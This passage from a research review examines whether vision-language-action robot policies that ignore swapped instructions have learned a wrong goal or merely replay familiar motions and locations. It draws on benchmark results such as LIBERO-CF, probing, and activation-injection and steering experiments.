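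### What changing both the object and the request shows

Changing only the instruction doesn't rule out several of these descriptions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) tested a policy that puts a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers named a different fruit in the same scene, the policy went for the original one in all 10 episodes. This fits both the wrong goal of getting that fruit and a habit of going to that place. They then restored the instruction and swapped the fruit's position with another object's. The policy grasped the moved fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and went to the old place in the rest, so a habit of going to that place describes its behaviour better. The 3 is a lower bound, because the score doesn't distinguish reaching for the wrong object from missing the right one.

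*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the possibilities more carefully in six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. The first test swapped the requested object with another one without changing the instruction. Five models closed almost exclusively at the old place. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Some of these are ambiguous, because in two of the five tasks the swap put the object where another training task's target had been, so a policy returning to a familiar place would also have reached it. Excluding those cases leaves 29 of the 42.

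They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, one that had stood elsewhere in its own training scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location from the scene's original task. The π0 family mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, though it was no longer there. If asked for the soup, such a policy would go to where the soup had stood on some other table. The instruction affects where the policy goes, but the object's current position doesn't, and none of the descriptions in the grocery table covers this behaviour.

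### Do success rates verify anything?

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about physical skill. They divide what a VLA does into working out what the instruction and the scene mean, and deciding how to move given physical properties such as mass and friction. They argue that higher success rates can't show that a language model's knowledge carries over to physical skill, though researchers often read them that way. A policy might succeed through good physical judgement, through understanding the request, or because the test resembles its training data. Failures are just as ambiguous. RT-2, an early VLA, approached the right objects but couldn't control a rolling pen, and a success rate would count that the same as choosing the wrong object.

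Chen and colleagues write that current benchmarks don't test the assumption of physical reasoning in VLAs, but that the assumption is not "untestable in principle". This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, that nobody can verify it. They propose varying the physics of a task while holding its meaning fixed, and then doing the reverse.

Most of this also applies to goals. A bottle in the basket counts as a success whether the arm is trying to get the dressing, following the instruction or repeating a motion. The remedy applies too, because the two changes at the grocery table are controlled variations of the same kind.

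Chen and colleagues' claim that image-and-text training can't teach a model about mass or friction doesn't carry over to goals. Two cups can look identical and differ in weight, but a camera can see which grocery is which and where it stands. This should make goals easier to test than physical reasoning. But goals are also harder to test because the list of possible goals has no end, whereas Chen and colleagues want to separate two abilities that they can name in advance. For example, a researcher who only moved the object would have seen π0 return to the old place, and could easily have attributed this to the scene. Researchers had to change the instruction to show that the request determines which place π0 goes to.

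## Testing the wrong-goal reading on swapped instructions

We can apply the checklist for goal misgeneralization to the grocery table. The training signal was correct, because the operators did what each instruction described. The policy performs its training tasks well, but when someone asks for the soup, it fetches the dressing, even though it could have fetched the soup. It moves competently while getting the wrong item, and "get the dressing" predicts its behaviour better than any fixed motion does. If all of this is true, the arm has the wrong goal.

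The largest set of swapped instructions comes from LIBERO-CF ("CF" stands for "counterfactual"), a benchmark that Fang and colleagues built for *When Vision Overrides Language*. Its results support some of these premises much better than others.

### Fifty swapped tasks

LIBERO-CF consists of instruction swaps in LIBERO's layouts. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in the original task.
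- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one that the operators picked up.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for several steps that involve new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Fang and colleagues measure a grounding rate and a success rate. The grounding rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the target object, whatever happens next. The success rate is the share in which the robot completes the task. Both rates are calculated for the new instruction (the "faithful" score) and for the scene's training task (the "biased" score). A run in which the gripper touches both objects counts towards both grounding rates, so the two can add up to more than 100%.

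They ran each task 50 times. The table shows averages over the four suites. X-VLA is a smaller model, with 0.9 billion parameters.

| Policy | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the training object | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
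| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The same OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks. The policies therefore do what training rewarded but fail when the instruction changes, as the argument requires.

The bias toward the training task varied across policies and test suites. On CF-Spatial, π0 completed the instructed task more often than the training task (34.4% against 19.1%), and X-VLA did the same on CF-Long (47.6% against 9.1%). On CF-Object, however, no policy completed more than 5.8% of the instructed tasks. At least a quarter of π0.5's runs and 45% of π0's completed neither task. A wrong goal that the policy pursues competently doesn't explain those runs.

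### The scene is the training scene

The policy completes the training task 78.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it is competently pursuing a wrong goal, because the layout comes from its training data. A policy that ignores the instruction receives almost the same input as in training, so the biased score mostly shows that it can still do what it learned to do. CoinRun's agents had to play levels they had never seen, whereas a policy can repeat its training task in LIBERO-CF without handling anything comparably new. Even replaying a recording of the operator's movements, without a camera, might score well.

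The objection succeeds against the biased score. A defender of the wrong-goal reading can reply that Shah and colleagues' definition depends instead on whether the policy could have done what the instruction asked. If it could, and fetched the dressing anyway, something other than lack of skill explains the failure.

Fang and colleagues have a test that bears on this. They took the CF-Spatial scenes, removed the object that the training task used, and gave the robot the same new instructions:

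| Policy | Touched the instructed object, before → after removal | Completed the instructed task, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Average success doubled without further training. For π0.5, the difference suggests that in about 30% of runs the policy had the skill to do the task, but the training object kept it from doing so. This is evidence for the premise that it could have fetched the soup.

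The case for the wrong-goal reading is much weaker for OpenVLA-OFT. That policy has the most lopsided scores in the benchmark, but when the training object was removed, it completed only 14.4% of the instructed tasks and never touched the right object in about two thirds of runs, so most of its failures may be capability failures.

Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, because a gripper that picks objects at random will touch the right one more often when there is one fewer on the table. Giving the robot an empty instruction in the same cleared scenes would show how much of the gain came from understanding the request.

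The result also fits a wrong goal less well than it first appears to. An arm whose goal is to get the dressing should search, stall or reach for something similar when the bottle is gone, but the policies in this test more often followed the instruction. That looks more like an association between the training object's appearance and a familiar task, which weakens when the object is gone, giving the instruction more influence. An arm with several ranked goals would also behave this way, but this one experiment would be our only evidence for the ranking.

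Grasp positions are consistent with these competing influences. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials on CF-Spatial tasks. The grasps clustered tightly around the training object under the training instruction, but spread around both that object and the requested one when the instruction was swapped.

### Cheaper ways to bring out the ability

Two more experiments by Fang and colleagues come close to the quick tuning that Shah and colleagues use as a test of capability.

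One of them amplifies the effect of the instruction without altering the policy's weights. At each step, the robot computes an action with the instruction and an action from the images alone, and combines them:

action = image-only action + ω × (action with instruction − image-only action)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the images alone would move the gripper 2 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces that to 1 cm. The instruction has contributed 1 cm to the right. Setting ω = 3 triples that contribution, so the gripper moves 1 cm to the right and the instruction now determines the direction. Fang and colleagues, who call the method Counterfactual Action Guidance, used ω = 1.5 for π0.5 and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

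When Fang and colleagues got the image-only action by running π0.5 without its instruction, the policy completed the training task in 43.5% of runs, down from 60.9%, and the instructed task in only 16.8%, up from 13.2%. When they trained a separate image-only policy instead, π0.5 completed the training task in 36.2% of runs and the instructed task in 21.7%. So most of the runs that no longer completed the training task completed neither task. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 2.1% of runs at best. If the policies were fully able to follow the instructions and the training task merely suppressed that ability, we would expect weakening the training task to make them complete the instructed task more often than they did. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't supply a skill that a policy lacks.

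The other experiment used a real Franka arm and a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene. It varied how many demonstrations of the other tasks were added. These tasks were picking up the left cup, picking up the right cup, putting a cup on a plate and putting it in a basket, with ten trials of each. The policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no added demonstrations, 8 with one per task and 22 with two per task. Successes on the basket task rose from 0 to 8 out of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning on two extra demonstrations per task is about as quick as tuning gets, so this policy probably meets the capability requirement, at least for simple changes to a familiar task.

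### Three identical cups

The same robot provided the clearest case for the wrong-goal reading. It faced three identical white cups and had been trained on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one, but only one each for the left and the right. When Fang and colleagues asked for the left cup, it went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials, and when they asked for the right cup, it did so in 7 of 10. It lifted the middle cup in all 15 of those trials.

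This case meets more of the checklist than anything in the simulated benchmark. The cups are identical, so the policy has the skill to grasp the others, although it may not understand "left" and "right". The researchers also randomly moved the objects between trials. Unless those changes were very small, a fixed motion would sometimes have missed, so "pick up the middle cup" describes the behaviour better than "repeat the recorded movement".

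However, it is one scene and 20 trials, and the other scenes are less clear. Fang and colleagues tested eight scenes with two rarely or never demonstrated instructions each, 160 trials in all. Adding up their results gives:

| What the robot went for | Trials | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The instructed task | 104 | 61 |
| The scene's training task | 41 | 37 |
| Another wrong task | 13 | 10 |
| Nothing in particular | 2 | 0 |

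The robot succeeded in about 90% of its attempts at the training task, but only 59% of its attempts at the instructed task. We would expect this gap, because it had 20 demonstrations of the training task and one or none of the instructed task. But it attempted the instructed task in nearly two thirds of trials, and 27 of the 41 trials in which it attempted the training task instead came from two scenes.

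The other scene, besides the one with the cups, was one in which the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the researchers asked for only the apple, it added the banana in 8 of 10 trials. It may have had the goal of getting both fruits onto the tray, or it may have learned a sequence that runs to the end once it starts. Taking the banana off the tray after the robot had finished would help distinguish these explanations, because a policy with that goal should put it back.

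The third kind of error in the table doesn't fit a wrong goal learned in training. When the researchers asked for a Rubik's Cube, the robot picked up a basketball in three trials, although the fine-tuning data contained neither object. In a scene with three identical corn cans, it had learned to pick up the one on the table, but in all seven of its mistakes it confused the can on the plate with the can in the bowl. These errors are what we would expect from a policy that understands the instruction poorly, not from one whose goal is to get the training object.

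### Which instructions can reveal a wrong goal

Researchers also test these policies with blank, reworded and negated instructions, but the failures are not all evidence of the same thing. A goal is wrong only in relation to an intended one. If the instruction is blank or nonsense, nobody has asked for anything, so an arm that puts the dressing in the basket has not disobeyed. Its behaviour shows how much the image alone can determine. A paraphrase sets the same goal as the original instruction, so a failure there shows a problem with language or skill, while a policy can succeed even if it ignores the instruction.

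Negated instructions are harder to interpret. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, told π0.5 not to do the task in front of it. It completed the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. π0.5 failed to follow the instruction, but "do not put the soup in the basket" rules out one outcome without specifying another, and it contains nearly all the words of the familiar command. A policy that responds to the nouns would behave the same way as one with the goal of moving the soup.

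Swapping the instruction is a good test for a wrong goal only if the robot can carry out the new request. When Grant and colleagues replaced the object's name in the instruction, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60% to 90% of runs on LIBERO-Object. But if the newly named object wasn't on the table, the robot couldn't have obeyed, so completing the original task is weak evidence that it had a different goal. LIBERO-CF avoids this problem because all its new tasks are feasible.

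### What happens without an instruction

Both groups also measured success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed, and their figures differ:

| Policy and study | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Fang and colleagues (LIBERO-CF) | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Grant and colleagues | 58.0% | 96.0% | 12.0% | no figure |
| π0.5, Fang and colleagues (LIBERO-CF) | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
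| π0.5, Grant and colleagues | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 56.6% |

For π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, the two figures are 25 points apart. A smaller batch of 50 runs by Grant and colleagues gave 22%, and Xie and Alanwar's figures were higher than those of both studies. The policies may have differed slightly, since π0.5 completed 98.2% of the LIBERO-Object tasks with correct instructions in one study and 91.0% in the other. Grant and colleagues also ran their larger batch from a single starting layout per task. If a policy does badly from that layout, it lowers the result of all 50 runs of the task, so the 500 runs over ten tasks give less information than 500 independent runs would.

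The share of tasks that a policy completes without instructions can vary between benchmarks. In Grant and colleagues' tests, SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, completed none of 500 LIBERO-Object runs with an empty instruction. On the easy tasks of another benchmark, MetaWorld, a version of the same model had a success rate of 82% with an empty instruction and 85% with the right one.

π0 shows why an empty string is a poor substitute for a swap. With no instruction, it completed 26.8% of LIBERO-Object tasks. On CF-Object, where the instruction asked for something else, it completed the training task in 45.0% of runs. The two suites may not match scene for scene, but π0 seems to do the familiar task more reliably when someone asks for a different one than when nobody asks for anything. An empty instruction can disrupt the movement, as other unfamiliar input can, and make a policy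 look more dependent on language than it is.

Both studies found that, without instructions, policies succeeded on LIBERO-Goal at about the chance rate or below it. Choosing randomly among the ten tasks would succeed 10% of the time. In both studies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 completed 92.6% to 98.0% of the tasks with correct instructions and 5.8% to 12.0% without instructions. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0 fell to 3.4%. In Grant and colleagues' tests, X-VLA fell to 10% and GR00T N1.5, a model designed for humanoid robots, fell to zero.

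So these policies do use language where training required it, though they may only be matching ten sentences to ten tasks. The same policy follows ten different instructions in one scene and ignores its instructions in another, so a single fixed goal, such as getting the dressing, can't describe its behavior. If it has a wrong goal at the grocery table, that goal applies only there or in scenes that look similar.

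### The right object, badly handled

Success rates also don't separate ignoring an instruction from failing to carry it out. An arm that goes to the requested soup but drops it has the right goal and not enough skill. In LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs but completed the task in only 13.2%.

*From Intention to Execution*, whose lead author is a different Fang, separates the two. Fang and colleagues call their 50 simulated tasks INT-ACT and record three things for each run. The intention is correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. The other two measures are whether it grasps that object and whether it completes the task. The averages over all tasks were:

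| Policy | Correct intention | Grasp | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on BridgeData V2 as its only robot data | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, fine-tuned from its released version | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |

Taken at face value, these scores would mean that most of the failures are capability failures. But the intention score is easy to earn, because the original scenes that INT-ACT extends contain only the object to move and the place to put it. An arm that moves sensibly will pass close to the right object without having to choose it over another.

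Fang and colleagues made choosing harder by adding distracting objects. With distractors alone, the fine-tuned π0 had correct intentions 82.9% of the time, but this fell to 38.9% when the instruction also described the object indirectly. In one scene, they asked for "rabbit's favorite vegetables", meaning a carrot, with a toy bunny nearby. The policies moved the wrong object far more often than with the distractor or the indirect wording alone. In another scene, an orange stood near a box of orange juice, and all the policies often disturbed the wrong object.

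These mistakes are the opposite of those in LIBERO-CF, where the look of the scene overrode the words. Here, the arm seems to have reached for an object because it matched a word in the request too literally. Neither a replayed motion nor a goal left over from training explains why an arm would reach for the orange.

The three scores also show that choice and movement depend closely on each other. When the researchers changed only where the object should go, the grasping rate changed by as much as 40 points. An arm with a stable goal and a separate grasping skill should grasp a carrot equally well whether the destination is a plate or a keyboard.

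### Knowing the place but not the object

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) used a simpler task so that they could control the layout. A simulated Franka arm had to pick up one of five objects on a table (an apple, an orange, a Rubik's Cube, a mug or a marker) when told to "grasp the [object]". They scored whether the arm succeeded, whether it grasped any object, and whether it ended within 5 cm of the requested object, which they called "reach".

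In the easiest version, each object stayed in its own region of 4 by 6 cm, about as much variation as in LIBERO. In the hardest, objects could be anywhere on a surface of 35 by 50 cm. The researchers trained policies separately for each version. These were SmolVLA's results over 100 trials each:

| Where the objects could be | Success | Grasped anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
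| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The two middle rows show most clearly that a policy can choose the right object but grasp it poorly. SmolVLA nearly always ended up beside the requested object, yet it picked anything up only about half the time. It must have used the camera to correct its path, because it came within 5 cm of the object 100% of the time. If objects are spread evenly over a region of 12 by 16 cm, an arm that repeats one motion per object and always stops in the centre would come that close only about 41% of the time.

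But it may have used the instruction only to choose a region, because each object had always been in the same region. Emukpere and colleagues tested this by training SmolVLA with each object in three of the five regions and then placing the object in one of the other two. The regions were small, and every object and every region had appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. Success fell from 44% to 0%, and reach fell from 100% to 2%. An arm that chose a region at random would have ended near the right object about 20% of the time, so SmolVLA was almost certainly going to places where that object had been during training. It still grasped something in 31% of trials.

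Here the policy moved competently to the wrong object, even though the request was feasible and the requested object was in view. Its goal is best described as a set of places, selected by the word in the instruction. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in π0. Neither policy pursued one object regardless of the instruction, which is what the simplest version of the wrong-goal reading predicts.

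More varied training should help such a policy learn to look for the object itself. But in Emukpere and colleagues' hardest version, where location doesn't reveal which object is which, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations left SmolVLA at 1% success and raised π0.5 only from 4% to 6%. They conclude that the policies learn to grasp but can't connect the instruction to the right object. They cite as evidence that SmolVLA's success rose to 15% when only one object was on the table and it no longer had to choose.

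In the paper's own figures, adding a second object reduced the rate of grasping anything from 24% to 4%, and the rate of reaching the requested object from 38% to 4%. If the second object had only made the policy choose wrongly, the arm should have grasped something about as often as before and reached the requested object about half as often. This suggests that the second object disrupted the arm's movement as well as its choice. Even with a single object, the policy failed 85% of the time, so on a fully randomized table most of its failures are not cases of an arm competently pursuing the wrong goal.

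## Whether anything inside the policy represents a goal

Testing a policy with swapped instructions can't show how it settles on a task, so several groups have looked inside the networks. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for the next. Researchers can record these numbers, search them for information, and overwrite them while the robot is moving.

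### Words, task and outcome

People who say that a policy represents its goal may mean quite different things. Suppose someone at the grocery table asks for the soup to go in the basket. The network might encode any of these:

| What the network encodes | At the grocery table | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the instruction | The request contained "soup" and not "dressing" | We can tell the instructions apart from the activations |
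| The choice of task | The arm will do the soup task and not the dressing task | Changing the activations makes the arm do a different task |
| The outcome | The soup is in the basket | After such a change, the arm brings the outcome about even when objects move, and stops once it is achieved |

Only the last row describes a goal representation in the full sense, an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it as circumstances change. An internal state can determine which task the policy performs without representing the task's outcome, just as a jukebox button determines which record plays but contains no information about how the song ends.

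Neither definition of goal misgeneralization requires a goal representation, but finding one would help us predict what the arm will do in untested situations.

### Information that the policy may not use

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new activations, they contain that information, but the policy may not use it. For example, a layer might output two numbers. One gives the position of the dressing, and the other is 1 if the request was for soup and 0 if it was for dressing. If the next layer multiplies the second number by zero, a probe on the first layer can still recover the request perfectly, but the request won't affect what the arm does.

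Grant and colleagues trained probes on five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5). Probes on the late layers identified the category of the instruction with over 99% accuracy. The researchers conclude that all five architectures encode the instruction, but that four give it less weight than vision when the scene alone reveals the task. The exception is presumably SmolVLA, whose LIBERO version failed every run with an empty instruction.

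A classifier could probably reach the 99% without identifying any object, because the categories appear to be the kinds of prompt used in the experiments, such as normal, blank and negated ones. π0.5 also made little use of the object's name. When Grant and colleagues changed the name on LIBERO-Object but kept the scene, the gripper's final position didn't differ significantly between names over 220 runs (p = 0.25).

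Probes for the state of the world have the same limitation. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that recover the gripper's position from the activations of four VLAs, with R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. But some of these models receive measurements of the arm's position as an input, so the probes may only be recovering that input. The paper points out that predicting a feature doesn't establish that anyone can use it to steer the policy.

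Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, measured how the embedding of the environment's state changed from one moment to the next. They found that probes could recover this change better from OpenVLA's activations than from a baseline, and take this as evidence of an internal world model. However, OpenVLA has to compute the arm's next movement, which largely determines how the next image will differ from the current one, so a probe might recover the change from the planned movement alone. Even a real world model wouldn't be a goal, because a system can predict an outcome without aiming for it.

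Even a nearly complete description of the activations can leave out what the policy relies on. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with these reconstructions. At layer 16 the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA sorts its movements into bins, so small errors can push a movement into the wrong bin and then accumulate. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95%.

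### Playing one task's activations into another

To find out what the activations do, Grant and colleagues overwrote them. They recorded a policy while it successfully carried out a task A. They then started it on another task B, in B's scene and with B's instruction, and at every time step t they replaced some of its activations with the recorded ones:

activations at step t of B, layer ℓ ← activations at step t of A, layer ℓ

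For π0.5, the main experiment overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers, at all 50 positions from which the model computes its next 50 movements. The rest of the network processed B's images and instruction as usual. In fewer than 5% of runs, B lasted longer than the recording, and the policy then continued on its own.

To measure the effect, they compared each movement with the one from A and the one from B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

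Δ = similarity to A's movement − similarity to B's movement

override rate = share of steps with Δ > 0.05, among steps with Δ above 0.05 or below −0.05

A movement with a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B has Δ = 0.7 and counts as overridden. One with 0.51 and 0.49 is a tie and drops out. The formula counts time steps, although Grant and colleagues mostly describe the results as shares of episodes. They also report rates without leaving out the ties:

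| Policy | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, all steps counted |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Only π0.5's result holds no matter how we treat ties. The columns aren't strictly comparable for X-VLA and GR00T, because their second figure is based on the gripper's velocity. When Grant and colleagues compared X-VLA's movement commands and counted every step, they got 39.5%.

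SmolVLA's 52.1% is harder to interpret because it averages two different experiments. Overwriting SmolVLA's action expert gave a rate of 78.6%, and overwriting its vision-language model gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to SmolVLA's design, which interleaves the two parts of the network. But they also had to overwrite only part of what each layer passes on there, so a weaker intervention may partly explain the lower rate.

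A rate near 50% also isn't evidence that task A has taken over, because a movement that resembles neither task will be scored as either one about equally often. With random activations of the same size injected into π0.5, 50% of 50 runs counted as overridden, and 45.5% of 200 runs in a repeat. π0.5's 99.6% rate depends on the content of the recording, since disruption alone would have given about half.

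The override rate is weaker evidence about the arm's path than "replaying task A" suggests. When Grant and colleagues played the recorded steps to π0.5 in shuffled order, the rate was still 87%, though an arm that makes A's movements in the wrong order is unlikely to complete A. They therefore also compared the shapes of whole paths, and 90.7% of the injected runs on LIBERO-Goal were closer to A's path than to B's. On the long tasks the figure was 45.8%, which they attribute to differences in run length.

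### The toy that moved

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical arm, a UR10e. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it completed 76% of 210 test trials. They then injected activations from each of two tasks into the other. The tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one.

With the block recording injected, an arm told to move the toy stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. With the toy recording, an arm told to stack the blocks did the toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials without injection and in one of 48 with random activations.

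Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and injected the activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, usually on air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

Grant and colleagues call what they injected a "coordinate-bound motor program", a stored movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They think it explains why VLAs fail when an object moves a few centimetres. The 50 trials look like strong evidence for trajectory replay and against any goal that involves the object.

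### Why the arm couldn't have gone anywhere else

π0.5 computes its movements by flow matching. It starts from random numbers, ε, and its action expert repeatedly outputs a small change that brings them closer to a sensible movement. If V is the sum of these changes, the recorded movement was

a(A) = ε(A) + V

During injection, the last two layers contain the recorded activations, so the changes add up to the same V whatever the cameras see. The new movement is therefore

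a(new) = ε(new) + V = a(A) + ε(new) − ε(A)

On the physical arm, Grant and colleagues reused the recorded random numbers, so the last two terms cancel and the arm receives the recorded movement. They checked this in simulation, where reusing the numbers reproduced the original movement exactly.

So camera input could not affect the motors during the injection. An arm that starts in its usual pose and receives the recorded commands will go to the recorded place, even if the rest of the network perfectly represents "toy in the bowl". Similarly, if we recorded the nerve signals with which a person picks up a cup, moved the cup, and then drove her muscles with the recording, her hand would close where the cup used to be. We would learn nothing from this about whether she wants the cup or knows where it is.

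Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and injection overrode all 54 runs at each size. If the method nearly determines the result, the amount of training data shouldn't matter, so this finding doesn't necessarily support the idea of a fixed program.

In the other simulated runs, the random numbers did not match. In two checks, the mismatch shifted the movement by 2.18 and 3.73, when the movement's size was only 1.03. The override rate stayed high because it compares only directions, over a whole run. But an arm with errors that large would fail at almost anything, so π0.5 completing task B in only 2.6% of injected runs is weak evidence that it was doing task A.

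The experiment shows that by layer 16, π0.5 has already turned whatever it is doing into particular movements, and no later step adjusts them to the scene. We should expect that of nearly any network whose last layers output movements. Grant and colleagues also didn't try shifting the whole simulated world, so they acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the scene and not to the workspace.

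The most informative trials may be the ones without injected activations. When the researchers moved the object and gave only the instruction, the same policy reached for the object in its new place. They report no success rate for this, but they rightly conclude that the fixed position comes from the injected activations. This π0.5 used its cameras to find the object, which trajectory replay cannot do.

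### Changing the task further upstream

If the last layers hold finished movements, a goal would have to be represented earlier in the network. Grant and colleagues argue that in VLAs with a separate action expert, the vision-language model selects the task and the expert generates the movement. Overwriting SmolVLA's expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while overwriting its vision-language model mostly made the arm stall. Their probe results also support this division. In π0.5, the vision-language model's activations identified the task with up to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 62.6% in the expert's last layer. In SmolVLA, the expert's activations contained much more information about the physical state than the vision-language model's.

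Stalling is poor evidence for this division, because damage to almost any essential part of a network could cause it. A better test puts a task in. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length and then edited the vision-language model's activations, mostly at the positions of those words. The edits came from the difference between the activations with the true instruction and with the filler. Most of the tests used LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. The table shows how often the policy completed the chosen task:

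| Condition | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 91 of 100 | 86 of 90 |
| Filler words, no edit | 12 of 150 | 3 of 100 | 2 of 90 |
| Filler words, edit for the chosen task | 113 of 150 | 93 of 100 | 50 of 90 |
| Filler words, random edit of the same size | 6 of 150 | 10 of 100 | 3 of 90 |
| Filler words, edit for another task | 2 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 90 |

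On five LIBERO-Object tasks, SmolVLA went from 0 of 50 with the filler to 26 of 50 with the edit. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language model, barely responded.

This is causal evidence that something in four of the five policies selects the task. For π0.5, adding a single direction to the activations at layer 2 was enough. But layer 2 is very close to the input, so an edit at the word positions there may do little more than restore the instruction in another form. The average of the word vectors in "put the bowl on the stove" would distinguish that sentence from the other nine. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the edit adds a state that means "do this task" or only an imprecise copy of the words.

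Buurmeijer and colleagues changed which object a real arm picked up. Their method reads a feature with a linear probe, f(x) = W·x + b, and makes the smallest change to the activations x that moves the reading into a target range. If the reading is too low, the change is

u = (target − f(x)) × W / |W|²

For example, if W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the reading is 7. To raise it to 12, the method adds 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8) to x, and the new reading is 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 1.8 = 12. A larger change to x could also give 12, but would be more likely to disturb the rest of the policy.

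In one test, π0.5 could pick up either a banana or a metal fork to put in a blender. It took the banana in 52% of 50 trials without intervention, in 40% when the prompt was changed, and in all 50 when the policy was controlled. In a second test, it could choose a glass bowl or a plastic one for an oven. It took the glass bowl in 48% of trials without intervention and in all 50 when controlled.

The intervention acted on the vision-language model and left the expert to work out the movements, so it provides better evidence about goals than replacing the expert's output does. But the unmodified policy already chose each object about half the time, and shifting an even choice is easier than reversing a strong preference. If the banana was usually on the same side of the table, the probe could also have learned to detect the banana's position rather than the banana itself. Buurmeijer and colleagues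 scored only whether the arm handled the right object, not whether the food reached the blender or the oven.

With the same method, the arm took a mug of coffee by the handle in 74% of trials, up from 14%. The method can change the grip, the object or the height of a lift, but that doesn't show that any of them is a goal for the policy.

Single features are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues found that editing individual features measurably lowered OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, the vision-language model barely responded, while the action expert collapsed almost regardless of which features were edited. A drop in success shows only that the feature mattered for something, and a lack of response may mean the network spreads the information over many features. Grant and colleagues also report that earlier work, led by Aiden Swann, used such features to change which object π0.5 chose without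 any instruction.

### Looking for the outcome

If an edit to a policy's activations represents an outcome, it should still work after the object moves. Work on π0 suggests that edits which select a task may fail this test. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* describes averaging the activations at the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations of a task. Putting this average back into π0 reproduced the task without a clear instruction, and blending the averages of two tasks made π0 combine parts of both into a sequence that nobody had demonstrated. But the paper concludes that the policy's behaviour rests on memorized trajectories and not on an understanding of objects or goals. Grant and colleagues summarize the finding as π0 mapping the names of objects to the places where they stood in the demonstrations. If so, a state that selects an object in π0 represents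 a location, or the movement to it.

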